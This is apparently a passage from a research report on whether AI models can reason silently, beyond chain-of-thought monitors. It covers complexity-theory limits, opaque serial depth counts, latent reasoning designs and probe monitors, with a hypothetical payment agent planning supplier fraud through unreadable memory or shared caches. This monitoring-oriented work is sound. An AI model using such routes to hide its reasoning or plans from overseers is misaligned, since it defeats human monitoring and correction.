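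Combining 16 permutations one at a time takes 15 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The work can also go in pairs, because combining the ninth and tenth permutations doesn't require the result of the first eight. One round combines the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once. That leaves 8 permutations, and further rounds leave 4, then 2, then 1. The total is still 15 combinations, but they fit into 4 rounds. For 1,024 permutations, going one at a time takes 1,023 steps, while working in pairs takes 10 rounds.

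Memorising more results can reduce the number of rounds further. A table of all 14,400 pairs of permutations is enough to combine them two at a time in each round. A network that had somehow memorised the result of every possible sequence of four, about 207 million entries, could combine the 1,024 permutations in 5 rounds.

Barrington showed in 1986 that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as the problem of combining a long list of permutations of five items. So if TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can combine arbitrarily long lists without writing out intermediate steps, at least with the fixed-point numbers used in Li and colleagues' theorem. Such a transformer can combine them if it writes one token per permutation.

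Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the problem. Without a CoT, accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With a CoT, even shallow models did well. A study by He and colleagues used a similar problem, with only 60 of the 120 permutations, and mostly trained four-layer models on lists of 8 to 128 permutations. Models that wrote down the running result solved lists of every length. Without a CoT, models solved only short lists, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers. Models that learned to write fewer tokens than there were permutations in the list also failed.

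A large model might do much better than these small ones. If each round of pairing took three layers, a model with 60 layers could do 20 rounds, enough for 1,048,576 permutations. Nobody has shown that a language model does this, and training may never produce the method. But the theorems so far don't rule it out, because they imply only that a model with any fixed number of layers fails at some length, which could be over a million.

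A long procedure need not be a serial one, so some natural designs for making a model write out its reasoning are weak. For example, a checklist might have 1,000 items, each of which can move an invoice between three statuses: clear, queried and blocked. Once the model has read the file, each item is a rule that assigns a new status to each old one. There are only 27 such rules, and applying two in a row has the same effect as applying one of the 27. Neighbouring rules can therefore be combined in pairs, in parallel, which reduces the whole list to one rule in 10 rounds. A checklist ten times longer needs only three or four more rounds.

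Tracing an owner through a series of holding companies has a similar shortcut. Following 16 links one by one takes 16 steps. But a transformer can process all the companies in parallel, first linking each one to its owner's owner, then doubling the distance each round, so that four rounds cover all 16 links. This is a simple case of graph connectivity, which Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve with a little depth. Because attention only covers earlier text, the order of the facts in the prompt may affect how easily a real model could do this.

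Duzan and Stickland found that some models needed written reasoning at 6 links and others not until 15. If each round of computation doubles the number of links a model has combined, that difference is only one round, because 6 links take 3 rounds and 15 take 4. No one has checked whether the models worked this way. Still, a designer who adds a few links to a chain may be adding much less than one serial step per link.

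### Steps that do not combine

Shuffles combine easily because the combined effect of two shuffles has a short description. Many procedures lack this property. Suppose part of a circuit receives 20 bits from the part before it. Summarising its behaviour before those bits arrive would generally require a table listing its output for every possible combination of bits. The table would have more than a million rows, and each additional bit would double its size.

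The circuit value problem is to work out what a given circuit outputs for given inputs. It seems to resist parallel shortcuts because it is P-complete: every problem in P can be restated as a question about some circuit. A fast parallel method for evaluating all circuits would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P, and few researchers believe that such a method exists. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on this problem when the transformer had few layers.

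But P-completeness describes the problem as a whole, and doesn't mean that every case needs many sequential steps. A circuit with 10,000 gates arranged in five layers takes only five rounds to evaluate. A company's payment rules might well be similar, with many conditions but only a few that depend on the outcome of others.

Iterated squaring, another of Li and colleagues' test problems, can have a shortcut that isn't obvious. The task is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by some other number. If we start with 3 and divide by 7, the first squaring gives 9, which leaves 2. The second gives 4, and the third gives 16, which leaves 2 again, so the results alternate. After a thousand squarings the answer must be 4, because a thousand is even. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of a version of this problem, but they divide by a very large number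 whose factors nobody else knows. Li and colleagues divided by primes below 1,000 and acknowledge that their version doesn't meet the technical conditions of the cryptographers' assumption, though their models still struggled to learn it without a CoT.

Planning under uncertainty is closest to the harms that worry a deployer. A standard model of it is the Markov decision process, in which the planner chooses an action at each step and chance then determines its next situation and reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan in such a process is P-complete, but that the problem becomes easy to do in parallel if every action has only one possible outcome. An agent that runs a fake supplier and doesn't know how the auditors will respond faces the hard version. If it can predict their every response, the planning may reduce to something like finding a path on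 a map.

The hardness result also applies to finding the best plan, and a fraud needs only a good one. Value iteration, a well-known planning method, starts with a rough value for every situation and updates all the values at once in each round. If the planner values a reward 10% less for each step of delay, 22 rounds are enough to cut the largest possible error to a tenth of its initial size. A few dozen rounds might therefore produce a plan that works, though a network would need to be wide enough to consider every situation.

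### Typical cases and lucky guesses

Results like these concern the worst case. A problem counts as hard if no shallow circuit solves every input, even if one solves 99.9% of them. A deployer needs problems that are hard on nearly every input, since an agent that can do harm on most days without writing out its reasoning is hardly safer than one that can do so every day.

He and colleagues deal with this by defining the ceiling of a task, the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach. Let x be an input drawn at random from the task and y(x) the right answer. The ceiling is the largest value of

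Pr[C(x) = y(x)]

over all circuits C within a given constant depth and polynomial size, including circuits that use randomness. A task is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed amount as inputs grow. It is maximally serial if the ceiling is no better than guessing.

They then prove that replacing a model's chain of thought with anything that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler or a repeat of the question, lowers accuracy to the ceiling or below, however the model was trained. In their experiments on permutations, models trained with three different kinds of reinforcement learning all dropped to chance when the researchers erased the chain of thought. Open reasoning models given the same problem in words also dropped to the guessing baseline.

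This is about as close as theory comes to load-bearing reasoning, meaning written reasoning that the model needed to reach its answer. But as He and colleagues point out, the chain only has to be useful to the model and need not be readable or honest. A deployer also has to know the task's ceiling to apply the theorem, and for most practical tasks nobody does. Even the permutation result depends on an unproved assumption when precision is logarithmic. The problem is in NC1, so an unconditional proof that TC0 circuits can only guess would also prove that TC0 and NC1 differ.

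Guessing can also be good enough for an attacker. If a harmful act requires picking the correct permutation out of 60, a model that can't compute it will still guess right about once in 60 attempts.

### What mathematicians have proved so far

The separation of TC0 from NC1 still appears to be open, even though AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. In August, *Open problems in complexity theory*, a community list, still included the problem of showing that TC0 doesn't contain NEXP, a class vastly larger than P. A proof that separated TC0 from NC1 would have solved that problem too.

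Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. They include a proof that randomness adds nothing to what a computer can do with very little memory. Fortnow judges that none of them brought the field closer to settling whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

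The closest result to a relevant separation came on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ. These classes are the counterparts of P and NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of handling bits. Anthropic's paper proves that computing the permanent of an n × n table of numbers takes more than polynomially many operations. Fortnow cautions in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. The result therefore doesn't strengthen any of the limits on transformers.

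Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. On 25 November the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that he now feels a proof is not far off. Eight days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, by person or machine. One of his reasons also applies to transformers. Proving that a transformer cannot compute something requires showing that every possible set of weights fails, and nobody really understands why neural networks are as powerful as they are. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1, since both lie inside P.

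Assumptions of this kind can also turn out to be false. Since 1999, many researchers had built on the exponential-time hypothesis, which sets a lower limit on how fast the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows with the puzzle's size. In October, OpenAI refuted it by finding a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof about VP and VNP brought it back to 96%. TC0 and NC1 probably differ, but a safety argument that relies on this should state the assumption.

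This assumption may matter less to a deployer than the literature suggests. At realistic input lengths n, log n is smaller than the number of layers in a large model, so requiring logarithmic rather than constant depth does little to prevent the model from solving a problem in one pass. A deployer needs problems that remain serial even when logarithmic depth is available, such as circuit evaluation. The hardness of these problems depends on a separate and equally unproved assumption that P is larger than NC.

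Some limits need no such assumption. Fixed-precision transformers stay within AC0, and it is a proven fact that AC0 circuits can't compute parity or combine long lists of five-item permutations. Chen, Peng and Wu proved another in 2024, which *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes as the first unconditional lower bound for transformers with several layers that generate text token by token. The task is to apply L functions one after another, each to the result of the last. A transformer with L layers can't do it if

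H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads (units that each do their own lookup) in a layer, d is how many numbers each head handles, p is the number of bits in each number and n is the length of the prompt. With written intermediate steps, the task becomes far easier.

With realistic values of 128 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side of the formula is 262,144. With only two layers, the exponent on the right is 1/256, so the prompt would have to be about 10¹³⁸⁷ tokens long before the theorem ruled anything out. Each further layer makes the required length far larger. The theorem establishes a limit in principle, but it doesn't constrain any existing model. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* likewise treats it as unknown whether the bottleneck affects ordinary benchmarks, whose prompts have a few hundred to a few thousand tokens.

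### From growing inputs to one invoice

The same difficulty affects all the theorems about complexity classes. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas a payment agent has a particular invoice and file and a fixed number of layers. For inputs of one fixed length, a very shallow circuit can in principle solve any problem by containing the answer to every possible input, provided it is large enough. So a deployer cannot use these theorems to show that 40 links are safe and 20 are not.

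Training can also do some of the serial work in advance. A person might take weeks to invent a scheme for avoiding a second review, but a model that has read about the scheme in court records only needs to recall it and fill in the names. Similarly, if an agent handles the same suppliers every month and its developer trains it on past cases, it may learn who owns each one and no longer need to trace holding companies, either in writing or internally. A task is most likely to stay serial if its details are new each time and each step depends on the result of the previous one.

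## Counting the unseen steps a model's design allows

Because a model's design is fixed, anyone who knows it can count the operations along the longest path through the model. This count helps a deployer judge how much a particular model can work out between one written token and the next, which theorems about growing inputs don't show. It is the idea behind opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026.

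### Why the number of layers is not enough

The number of layers would be the simplest measure, but what engineers call a layer does several things in a row. In a typical transformer, a layer rescales its numbers, does an attention lookup, rescales again, and passes the numbers at each position through a small network. One engineer might count that as one layer and another as four, and new designs make it even harder to decide what to count.

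Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by using circuit depth, which counts only serial work. It is a property of the function a network computes, so it doesn't depend on how anyone draws or programs the network.

Their circuits carry a number on each wire instead of a bit. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Each gate counts as one step, provided that all the numbers have the same fixed precision. For a network that computes a function f, the depth is

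Depth(f) = min over C of (max over P of length(P)),

where C is any circuit that computes f and P is any path through C. The size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, the values that training sets. This rules out enormous lookup tables.

In a language model's computation, people can read the contents of some points, such as the prompt and every written token. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between any of these points and the readable points that feed into it.

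Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable. But the network's own arithmetic is a circuit that computes the same function, so its depth gives an upper bound. The method traces the computation backwards from one readable point to the next. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest depth among the operations that feed it. Adding up n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs.

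### From nine steps to several thousand

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces a negative result with zero. That takes 2 steps.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). That takes 4 steps.
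- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps). That takes 3 steps.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network does 47 operations in all, but no chain of dependent operations is longer than 9.

They did the same count by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the text.

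| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The formula for the smallest model comes from its 26 layers, in 22 of which attention covers only the latest 512 tokens. The longest path through one of these 22 layers has 45 single operations and 12 long sums. Seven of the sums are over 1,152 numbers (11 steps each), two are over 256 numbers (8 steps each), one is over 6,912 numbers (13 steps) and two are over the 512 tokens (9 steps each). The path therefore takes 45 + 77 + 16 + 13 + 18 = 169 steps.

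In the other four layers, attention covers the whole text, so the last two sums take log₂ T steps each and the layer takes 151 + 2 log₂ T. Reading in a token and choosing the next one adds 48. The total is

22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T.

The longest text this model accepts is 32,768 (2¹⁵) tokens, so the bound is 4,370 + 120 = 4,490 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps. A payment agent that reads a thick file does far more work in parallel than one that reads a single invoice, but hardly any more in series.

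### A ceiling on steps and not a measure of skill

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does the count in a few seconds. It gives 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, which is higher than a count by hand because the program misses some shortcuts that a person would spot. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, lowered the bound for the same model to 1,954. They allow a gate to apply any function to two 32-bit values, which let them pack two of the model's 16-bit numbers into one value, merge successive operations into one gate, and run the rescaling alongside other work.

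So the same model has bounds of 5,728, 4,490 and 1,954, depending on who counts and how thoroughly they look for shortcuts. A bound means little without its method, and the bounds of two models can be compared only if the same method produced both.

These figures don't measure ability. The program calculates the bound from the model's design alone, so an untrained network with random weights gets the same bound as the finished model.

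A step also does not correspond to a step in a person's reasoning. Adding up 1,152 numbers takes 11 steps and may contribute only a small part of one attention lookup. Counting lookups may be more helpful. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers with one round of attention in each, so it can do at most 26 lookups in a row before it writes a token. Even 26 could be plenty for a task with a parallel shortcut, since four rounds of doubling are enough to trace an owner through 16 holding companies.

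A bound of this size may also provide little safety. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who had asked experts on circuit complexity about this. So far they agreed that limiting a circuit's depth achieves much only if the limit is very low, and Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post's author takes him to mean hundreds of layers. Today's models are not far below that, and Gemma 3 27B has 62. A deployer can therefore use opaque serial depth to compare designs, but can't use it to show that planning a particular fraud would take more steps than a model can do silently.

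### How the count grows with the design

The measure is most informative for comparing designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how depth grows for several of them. Below, L is the number of layers, D is how many numbers the network holds at each position, T is the number of tokens and R is the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | How information can move without readable text | Depth grows like |
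|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers, and from each token to the next within a layer | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | From the last layer back to the first, at every reasoning step | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory that nobody can read | From one session to the next | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

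A recurrent network keeps a running state, which it updates with each token. In a network with L layers processing T tokens, a path can go up a layer at most L times and along to the next token at most T times. With 26 layers and 32,768 tokens, that allows up to 32,794 moves, whereas a path through a transformer with 26 layers can only go up 26 times.

Some models that engineers call recurrent are shallower than this. Mamba, a well-known alternative to attention, normally updates its state one token at a time, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can run largely in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count its depth as only moderately higher than a transformer's. They judge the Chinese open-weight model Kimi-K3 similarly, though they consider its extra depth somewhat concerning.

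Latent reasoning raises the count far more. In Coconut, an experimental design from Meta, the model feeds its last layer's numbers back into the first layer instead of writing a token. If it does this 1,000 times, its depth is 1,000 times that of one forward pass. The hand-made bound for Gemma 3 1B would then rise to about 4.5 million steps.

A model can reason this way and still write ordinary text. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a design that writes a token as usual but also combines it with the top layer's numbers before the next pass. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) goes further by letting parts of each layer use what the same and higher layers computed for the previous token. A deployer reading either model's output would see a normal CoT, but the depth would still grow with every token because the longest path no longer has to go through the text.

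Mixture-of-experts models raise less concern. They replace part of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The chosen experts run in parallel, so adding experts makes the model wider but not deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a design that has 91 billion parameters but uses only 11 billion per token, and got a depth of 4,096. Gemma 3 12B, which is about the size of the part in use, has a depth of 11,268. Much of the gap arises because Gemma has 48 layers and the mixture-of-experts design has 28, but Gemma also has more steps per layer, about 235 compared with 146.

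A later count seemed to show the opposite, but it included a sorting operation that adds nothing to what a model can compute. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,235 steps for a mixture-of-experts model in the Gemma 4 family and 13,750 for a larger model without experts. The paper traces the excess to the sorting operation, which groups tokens by expert to save time and is later reversed.

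### Loops, and caches that turn them into something deeper

Running a looped transformer's whole stack of layers k times before it writes each token multiplies its depth by k. A model with 32 layers looped twice is about as deep as one with 64 layers, so looping is no worse in itself than adding layers. But the number of loops may be a setting that can be changed after the model is finished, when adding layers is hard.

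*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters that was trained with about 32 loops on average and could use 64 afterwards. Later looped models have used far fewer. Ouro loops four times, and Loopie, the largest published by September 2026, loops twice. It is unclear whether hundreds of loops would ever be worth the extra computation.

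The number of loops per token limits depth only if each token starts afresh, and a common way to save memory can prevent that. A transformer keeps a cache of the numbers that attention will need from earlier tokens. Suppose a model loops 10 times per token, but its cache has room for only five loops. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored. On the next token, loop 1 reads loop 6's result from that entry. The model can carry this result through five more loops and leave a new one for the token after that.

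Each token still gets only 10 loops, but the longest path grows by about five loops per token. After 1,000 tokens, it is about 5,000 loops long. This is true even if the tokens are just a row of dots, which can't carry a result from one pass to the next in an ordinary transformer. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Huginn's developers proposed a shared cache of this kind, and count its depth as growing in proportion to the length of the text.

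### One model with two very different depths

Every count depends on which points someone has marked as readable. This choice matters a lot for DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in 2026. It drafts a whole block of text at once and then revises the whole block in up to 48 passes.

Each pass receives the current draft from the previous one, which anyone can read, along with a list of numbers for each position that blends the words the model is considering there. If these lists count as unreadable, the longest path runs through all 48 passes, and Engels and colleagues put its depth at up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If the lists count as readable, the upper bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

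To decide between the two, Engels and colleagues removed every word from the lists to which the model gave a probability below 3%. This removed most of the information in the lists, but the model's scores on science, mathematics and programming tests stayed the same. Even in the earliest passes, more than 85% of the remaining words matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text. The lists seem to hold mostly guesses about the final wording, though Engels and colleagues concede that this argument isn't conclusive.

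However, reading only the finished text may not be enough. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was a necessary step in the calculation, but it appeared only in the drafts. A monitor for such a model should therefore read the drafts too, which would make it slower and more expensive.

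Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two general ways to judge whether a point is readable: test whether a person or another model can answer questions about the reasoning from its contents, or look at what training rewarded there. If training mainly rewarded imitating human text, the contents probably mean what they appear to mean. If it rewarded only usefulness to the next pass, there is no such reason to expect people to understand them.

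### Rules that apply before training

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the second approach into rules. A point in the computation counts as readable if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires the following:

- The model first learned to produce its output at that point by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, computer code or images.
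- The output can contain only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning. This excludes blends of words, newly invented tokens and raw internal numbers.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

They add that training must not send corrections backwards through that point, since this could gradually turn its contents into whatever best suits the next pass.

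Under these rules, DiffusionGemma has high depth because its lists aren't tokens. Sheffield and colleagues value the tests by Engels and colleagues, but expect such methods to work less well on larger models. Their rules classify a system by its design, and later evidence about its contents doesn't change the result.

The rules also deliberately exclude the effects of training. A CoT still counts as readable if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, or if the developer has penalised long answers or trained the model on what its reasoning should look like. A developer can also train a model to do several written steps in one forward pass without changing its depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want an answer before training begins, when a developer can still choose another design. A deployer therefore can't tell from a low depth whether the model writes clearly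 or how much it has learned to do without writing it out.

Applying the rules to open-weight models, they found that depth has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. For a standard transformer, their estimate is

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 from their detailed count. Doubling D adds only four steps per layer, and doubling the text adds one.

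Across the models examined, depth grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. Under a standard rule for allocating a training budget, that number grows with the square root of training computation, so depth should grow with the eighth root. If training computation keeps rising fivefold a year, depth will rise by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text was deeper than 17,000 steps. Switching to latent reasoning could increase depth at once by more than decades of such growth would.

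The count can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high count because each of its 61 layers repeats a small rescaling calculation many times. These repetitions add about 12,200 steps to the longest path, but each calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues regard this result as a flaw in their definition. A developer in this position could explain the exception without revealing much about the model's design.

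### Whether a monitor can read reasoning that has no words

If a developer adopts latent reasoning, a deployer might still monitor the internal numbers. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that reason in text with models that reason in internal numbers, all built from the same 1-billion-parameter base model. In some questions, the user suggested the correct answer as a hint, and the monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer.

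The researchers could tell whether a model had used the hint because they ran every question with and without it. They had trained the models to rely on hints, since some rarely did so on their own. They then tried several monitors, including language models that read the text and probes that read the models' internal numbers.

The probes did best overall, whether or not the model had reasoned in text. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, they scored 0.91 for the model that wrote out its reasoning and 0.87 and 0.85 for the two that reasoned in numbers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar questions about everyday situations, they scored 0.76 for the model that wrote and 0.74 and 0.53 for the other two. The 0.53 was 0.25 lower than the score for the same model on familiar questions.

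Written reasoning helped a monitor mainly where it contradicted the answer. In mathematics, the model's answer differed from the number its working led to in 79% of the cases where it had relied on the hint, but in only 4% of the rest. The gap was smaller on the everyday questions, at 26% and 7%, because a model can find a plausible argument for almost any answer. On those questions, a monitor that read the reasoning did no better than one that saw only the answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the kind of task and access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words.

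This result is useful for simple influences, but taking a hint requires hardly any reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a probe could follow a long plan, such as a fraud that a model had worked out over hundreds of latent steps. Training a probe also requires many known examples of the behaviour, and a company will seldom have many examples of fraud by its own payment agent. Many deployers also can't see the model's internal numbers.

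### What to ask the developer

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer designs that need a CoT for serial reasoning, all else equal, until other methods give similar insight into a model. A deployer can apply the same preference when choosing a model, but most developers of leading models keep their designs secret. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) lists what they could disclose without revealing much. Together with the problems above, it suggests these questions:

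1. How deep is the model at the settings we will use, as a multiple of a named open-weight model's depth, with the same method for both?
2. Could the model run with more loops, and who controls that setting?
3. Does anything except written tokens carry results from later layers back to earlier ones, including through the cache?
4. Does the system store memories as text or as internal numbers?
5. Do its agents send one another anything that people can't read?
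6. Who outside the company has checked these answers?

The first two questions should be asked together. After reports that GPT-6 Astra loops its layers, OpenAI's chief scientist said its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that this would be equally true of a model whose depth someone could easily increase later. The chief scientist's statement also doesn't answer the third question. On the sixth, Redwood Research suggests that an outside evaluator wouldn't need to see the design. Interviews with employees might be enough, if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator.

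The last step is to work out the depth of the whole system. Suppose a company's payment agent passes its findings to a second agent, which checks the contract, and a third, which releases the money. If they exchange only written messages, the system is no deeper than its deepest forward pass. Under the rules of Sheffield and colleagues, text summaries and written notes from earlier payments don't add depth either.

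Suppose the payment agent also has a memory, stored as internal numbers, that it reads and rewrites with every invoice. After 1,000 invoices, the longest unreadable path runs through at least 1,000 forward passes. An agent running a fake supplier could revise its plan slightly with each invoice without ever having to write the plan in its CoT. Even if the model were an ordinary transformer, the memory would remove the main reason to expect such a long fraud to appear in text.

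Messages between agents need a separate check from depth. Redwood Research warns that agents that share parts of their caches might communicate a great deal while adding little depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also measuring the total computation done by any group of models connected without readable text in between. By that measure, three payment agents that share their caches count as a single system, even if each writes clearly.

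## Measuring what a model can do without writing anything

A model's depth limits how many steps it can take between written tokens, but depth doesn't show what the model can do within that limit, since an untrained network can be as deep as a trained one. Researchers test what a particular model can work out silently by giving it problems and preventing it from writing out its reasoning.

### Minutes of human work as a unit

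Some services let the tester write the first words of the model's reply, so the tester can begin it with "Answer:" to make the model write only the answer. With other services, the tester tells the model to answer immediately, turns down its reasoning setting, and checks that it produced no reasoning tokens.

A raw score means little because it depends on which problems the tester picked. Researchers estimate how long each problem would take a skilled person, then measure how the model's success rate falls as that time increases. The silent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving without writing any reasoning.

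Suppose a company gives a model 80 bookkeeping problems, and the model must answer each with a single number:

| Time a bookkeeper needs | Correct without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| 2 minutes | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| 4 minutes | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 8 minutes | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The tester fits a curve to these results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here P(t) is the chance that the model solves a problem that takes a person t minutes, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2 for any value of b. In the best fit, h is about 3.2 and b is about 1.9, so this model's silent time horizon is about 3.2 minutes.

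The minutes measure only how hard the problems are for people, since the model answers in moments. They also don't add up over a long text. A model that writes 100 tokens can't put 100 silent horizons of work into one plan, because a late layer's result can return to the early layers only through a token. But an innocent-looking token can carry such a result, such as a supplier's name in a list of things to check.

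### Easy mathematics in one pass

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a silent time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on easy competition mathematics.

Suitable problems were hard to find. On several well-known sets, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without writing anything and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests it had seen the answers in training. Greenblatt instead collected 907 problems from less familiar sources, including about 600 from an American middle-school contest and about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests. On these, the success rate fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

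Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an invitational contest for strong American school students. Nobody timed people on the problems. If the true times are twice the estimates, the horizon doubles to 7 minutes. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizon itself, because the same error affects every model tested on the same problems.

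Greenblatt also tested whether models can recall several facts in a row within one pass. An example is "Which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the age at which the mathematician Euler died?" The model has to recall that Euler died at 76, and then that element 76 is osmium. Models did better on such questions when the prompt repeated them, and some kept improving up to 20 repeats.

### Counting to 300 before the answer

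In theory, filler tokens such as dots let a transformer do more computation in parallel but add no depth. For years, language models seemed unable to use even this extra parallel computation. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced models' written reasoning with dots and found that the dots didn't improve performance. Other researchers later trained models to use dots, but only on a narrow algorithmic task.

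Of the models Greenblatt tested, Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the first to benefit measurably from filler text or repeated questions without special training. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after each mathematics problem raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem or adding 300 words of meaningless placeholder text also raised it to 51%, and adding dots raised it to 50%. Extra text of this kind made the silent time horizon about 1.3 times as long.

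The filler might have helped because the model took it as a sign that the tester expected a correct answer. To check this, Greenblatt changed the prompt to describe the filler as space to forget the problem. The change made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to come from the tokens themselves. The filler may help mainly with arithmetic, which these problems contain a lot of, and the results don't show whether it also helps with other kinds of reasoning.

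A payment agent may get similar help from its ordinary input. If a supplier's file follows the agent's instructions, every page of the file gives the model more positions at which to work on those instructions. A test without written reasoning that uses a two-line prompt could therefore underestimate what the model can do in use, so test prompts should be as long as the real ones.

### From 6 minutes to 40

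The largest reported jump came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. For mathematics, 凤凰网科技 reported figures of about 40 minutes for Astra and about 6 for the best earlier model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the pre-release tests behind those figures. In September, AISI had first estimated 30 minutes for Astra and warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

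Other researchers found a similar jump on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.5 on 37 tests from a collection called Think Fast. Some of the scores are:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Reasoning about causes | 44% | 100% |
| Predicting the results of software tests | 54% | 98% |
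| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The lookup result matters most to anyone who hopes to use a chain of linked facts to force a model to write out its reasoning. Astra followed chains of up to 10 lookups perfectly. In a different test by Duzan and Stickland, chains of 6 links were enough to make most models write out their reasoning.

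It was hard to turn these scores into a single horizon because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the tests, and a fitted curve can't show where a model starts to fail if it hardly ever fails. A direct fit to the short-answer tests gave 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added 10 imaginary tests, with problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. When they instead left out the tests Astra had mastered, they got 9 minutes.

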